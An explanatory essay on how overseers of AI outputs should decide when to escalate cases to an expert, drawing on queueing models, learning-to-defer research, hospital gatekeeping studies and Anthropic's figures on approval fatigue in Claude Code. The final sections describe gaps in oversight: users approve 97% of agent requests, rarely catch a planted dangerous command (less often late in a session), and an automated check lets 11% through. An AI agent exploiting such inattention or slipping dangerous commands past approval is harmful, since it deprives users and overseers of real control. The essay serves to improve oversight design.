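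Overseers with different abilities should escalate different cases. A pharmacy student, for example, might judge many drug questions that an office manager should escalate. Shumsky and Pinker show that a firm may be able to offer two contracts and let each type of gatekeeper choose the one meant for them, or design a single contract that leads both types to the right decisions.

Their model has perfectly regular arrivals and treatment times, so it leaves out the waiting that random arrivals cause. Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky (2005) include waiting costs in *Staffing and routing in a two-tier call centre* and find that, when these costs are high, it is better to send every customer straight to an expert unless the gatekeepers are highly skilled. Sending 100 outputs an hour straight to experts, at five minutes each, would take at least nine experts, so this approach suits only work where waiting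 costs are very high.

### A price that rises with the queue

With a single expert, each escalation also delays the cases behind it. We can account for this delay in the earlier threshold formula, q − c/V, by adding its cost to the expert's charge c. On average, λ/(μ − λ) cases are waiting or with the expert at any moment. If the escalation rate rises slightly, each extra case adds a total of μ/(μ − λ)² hours of delay, including its own.

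In the earlier pharmacist example, a correct decision was worth $50 and the threshold was 75%. Suppose each hour of delay costs $2 per case.

| Escalations per hour | Average time to a verdict | Total delay added by one more case | Cost of that delay | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 minutes | 15 minutes | $0.49 | 74% |
| 8 | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | $1.50 | 72% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 3 hours | $6.00 | 63% |
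| 11 | 1 hour | 12 hours | $24.00 | 27% |

At 11 escalations an hour, an overseer who considers only their own case counts an hour's wait, which costs $2. The true cost is $24 because the extra case also delays many others. With a threshold of 27%, even an overseer who is guessing between "right" and "wrong" should give a verdict. A team that lowered its threshold as the queue grew would rarely reach 11 escalations an hour, because fewer cases would qualify. The threshold should fall further if a busy expert starts to rush, by another 10 percentage points if the expert's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%.

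To lower the threshold from 75% to 63% through payment alone, the organiser would have to cut the fee for escalating from 7.5 to 6.3 cents, and change it again as the queue changed. People in the call-centre game overreacted to a visible charge for transferring, so changing pay often could have unpredictable effects. If overseers state a probability with each verdict, software can apply the current threshold without a change in pay.

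Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive such a rule for a language model that can pass questions to human experts. The price of escalating is the cost of the expert's review plus the expected increase in all future costs from making the queue longer. The model should defer when its chance of being right is below

1 − price/(cost of an error).

This matches the earlier formula for an expert who never errs, except that the penalty for deferring now depends on the backlog and the time left. If the queue is full, the model has to give its own answer.

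The system must also learn how often the model is right at each confidence level, which it can do only from answers that experts check. Suppose the model's 80%-confidence answers are right 60% of the time, but the first few that experts check are all correct. A system that relied on those few checks would stop sending such answers to experts, and so would never get the data to correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy, which rises only as evidence accumulates. When accuracy at each level is clearly above or below the threshold, the total extra loss from having to learn grows only logarithmically with the number of questions.

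They tested the method on maths and medical questions answered by Qwen models. In a medical test with 50,000 questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could answer each deferred question before the next arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs down when experts were slower. The method could also work for human overseers who state their confidence, but it assumes constant accuracy, and theirs may change with practice or tiredness.

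Other research limits the number of cases instead of setting a price. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) gives each expert a maximum for each batch of work, such as a day's cases. A monthly limit could still allow hundreds of cases to arrive on one day. If an expert settles 12 cases an hour, an organiser could collect a day's outputs and send the expert the 96 that would benefit most, which would take eight hours. This suits data labelling better than approving an AI agent's commands, because the agent can't wait until the evening.

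*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most methods in this research learn their rules in advance from existing data. Its method instead learns what each person or model is good at as it assigns them work, and keeps each within a long-run workload limit. This could help when several pharmacists and doctors share the escalated cases and the organiser doesn't yet know who is best at which.

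### What busy gatekeepers do

A long queue for the expert is a reason to escalate less. But if unchecked outputs are piling up, overseers should escalate difficult cases sooner, provided the expert has time. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a service agent who can make several attempts at a problem before transferring it. When they added a waiting room for customers, the simple rule of transferring the current customer when the waiting room is half full came close to the best possible results.

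Dada and colleagues also distinguish a "cold" transfer, which gives the expert no background, from a "warm" one, in which the first agent explains the problem. An overseer of AI could attach a note listing the sources they had checked. If this cut the expert's time per case from five minutes to four, the average time to a verdict at 11 escalations an hour would fall from an hour to 15 minutes. The note should leave out the overseer's verdict so that the expert judges independently.

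*Gatekeepers at work*, by Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, examines how workload affects referrals, using data on 16,355 births at a large British teaching hospital between 2008 and 2013. Midwives handled uncomplicated births themselves and referred mothers to doctors for forceps, vacuum or emergency caesarean deliveries. The midwives earned a fixed salary, so referring a mother did not reduce their pay.

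The researchers measured workload as the number of other patients per midwife in the three hours before each birth. They counted a birth as complex if the hospital had induced labour with drugs, and as simple if labour had started by itself. They also looked at epidurals, which relieve pain but require a midwife to stay with the mother for at least half an hour. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they estimated these rates:

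| | 0.39 other patients per midwife | 1.90 other patients per midwife |
|---|---|---|
| Simple births with an epidural | 32.0% | 22.8% |
| Simple births led by a doctor | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Complex births led by a doctor | 37.1% | 42.3% |

Busy midwives saved time on simple births by arranging fewer epidurals, and on complex births by referring more mothers to doctors. Doctor-led deliveries fell among simple births because an epidural makes a mother more likely to need a doctor's help. Across all births, the two changes cancelled out, and workload had no detectable effect on the referral rate. An organiser who tracks only the overall escalation rate could likewise miss a change in which cases overseers escalate.

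The effect on complex births, a rise of about 5 percentage points, is statistically significant but imprecise, and could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. The researchers considered whether busier midwives gave worse care, which would have made more referrals necessary. They found that workload had no effect on the babies' health scores and thought this explanation unlikely.

An epidural is an extra service, so cutting it differs from doing less checking. Still, rushed overseers might similarly skip optional checks, such as opening the cited source, on answers that look simple, and escalate more answers that look complicated. This would save them time but let through errors in simple-looking answers.

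Extra staff would not necessarily reduce the expert's workload either. Eight midwives on duty would have been enough for the existing level of service. The researchers predicted that with ten, doctor-led deliveries would fall by 2.1% for complex births and rise by 1.9% for simple ones, an overall increase of 0.3%.

Doctors in an emergency department also refer more patients when they are busy. Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2017), in *Gatekeeping under Congestion*, used data on over 350,000 visits to a British hospital. When crowding rose by one standard deviation, avoidable hospital admissions rose by 7.7%. They estimated avoidable admissions from the number of patients who left within a day with no recorded treatment. Wrongful discharges, where a patient came back within a week and had to stay, fell by 3.3%, though this drop could be due to chance.

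Freeman and colleagues argue that the doctors sent more doubtful cases to the wards because they considered a wrongful discharge the worse mistake. This created "false demand" for beds when beds were scarcest. An expert who reviews escalated AI outputs could face the same problem. Suppose the number of outputs rises from 100 to 110 an hour. If overseers keep escalating 10%, the average time to a verdict rises from 30 minutes to an hour. If the rush makes them escalate 10.8%, the average rises to more than six hours.

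### People who approve an AI agent's actions

When an AI agent asks its user to approve each action, the user receives the escalations. Too many requests might not produce a visible queue, because people can clear them by clicking "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day, and approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command or take a similar action. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they look more carefully at less routine decisions. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring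 a different approach.

Too many escalations can lead to too few when people tire of constant requests and turn them off. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% have written a rule that automatically approves some commands, and nearly all of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated AI check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

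| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. If these results are typical, asking users about every action adds very little to a good automated check. However, the testers worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than usual.

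Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Tiredness or habit could explain this drop, or people who click through quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests. The rate was low even at the start, so reducing the number of requests would probably not be enough to make these testers reliable. They could only approve or reject, so the study doesn't show whether they would have sent a suspicious command to a security specialist.

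### When the expert can't take every case

In the example with 18 escalations an hour, the expert leaves 6 unsettled. The organiser has several ways to deal with them:

| Method | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|
| Rank cases by stakes | Low-stakes cases may never reach the expert |
| Check a random sample | Some high-stakes cases go unchecked |
| Ask more non-experts | Non-expert time, and mistakes they share |
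| Use AI help | Some independence from AI errors |
| Block the output | Useful outputs that nobody has time to approve |

Ranking cases works best if it's based on how much the expert is likely to add, as well as the stakes. On average, the expert adds the value of a correct decision multiplied by the gap between their accuracy and the overseer's. If the expert is right 95% of the time, their review adds $17.50 to a $50 decision on which the overseer is 60% sure. It adds only $10 to a $200 decision on which the overseer is 90% sure, so the $50 decision should go first if both take equally long. Overseers might learn to exaggerate the stakes or their doubts to get a case seen sooner, so the organiser would have to check their ratings.

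Checking a random sample of verdicts lets the organiser estimate how often overseers are wrong, which is useful for data labelling and for evaluating a model. For example, the expert could spend 2 of their 12 hourly slots on outputs that overseers kept, which would provide 80 checks in a 40-hour week. If overseers guess on the 10 hard cases they miss each hour, about 5 of the 80 verdicts would be wrong. Sampling is a poor way to approve actions, because a dangerous command outside the sample goes ahead.

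Asking a second non-expert to screen the escalated cases can shorten the queue but also remove cases that need the expert. If the second person is no better than the first and the two people's doubts are independent, the second will send the expert about 5 of the 10 hard cases and 1 of the 8 easy ones. The expert could then give verdicts in about 10 minutes on average, but the team would miss 15 hard cases an hour instead of 10.

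A second stage can do better if it has more time or skill. The British emergency department had a separate unit for doubtful cases. Only 9.9% of patients went through it, and they could stay for up to 24 hours while a senior doctor's team did more tests. Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2020), in *Gatekeeping, Fast and Slow*, estimate that without this unit, unnecessary admissions would have risen from 4.34% to 4.96% of patients and wrongful discharges from 0.71% to 0.92%.

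The unit helped patients at high risk of an unnecessary admission but made no difference for those at low risk, so its success depended on the first doctors choosing the right patients. Freeman and colleagues estimate that sending it a random selection would have cut its benefit by more than half. They also estimate that moving enough staff from the main department for the unit to take 25% of patients would have reduced unnecessary admissions by up to a third. These estimates are for one hospital, but they suggest that an organiser might gain by taking a few non-experts off routine checking and giving them half an hour for each doubtful case.

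AI help could make the expert faster. If a model gathered the relevant passages from a drug leaflet and cut the expert's time per case from five minutes to three, the expert could settle 20 cases an hour. All 18 escalations would get a verdict, in half an hour on average. But the expert might overlook whatever the model left out, particularly if the same model wrote the answer. An AI check can also decide some cases by itself. Anthropic's does, but it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the test, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

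Blocking an output is the safest choice when an error would be serious, but it also stops useful work. In the earlier database example, approving a harmful command is five times as bad as rejecting a harmless one, so an overseer with no expert available should approve commands with a probability of harm below about 17% and block the rest.

Blocking disrupts work less if the agent can find another way to do the task. When Anthropic's automated check blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval from the people who approve 97% of requests.
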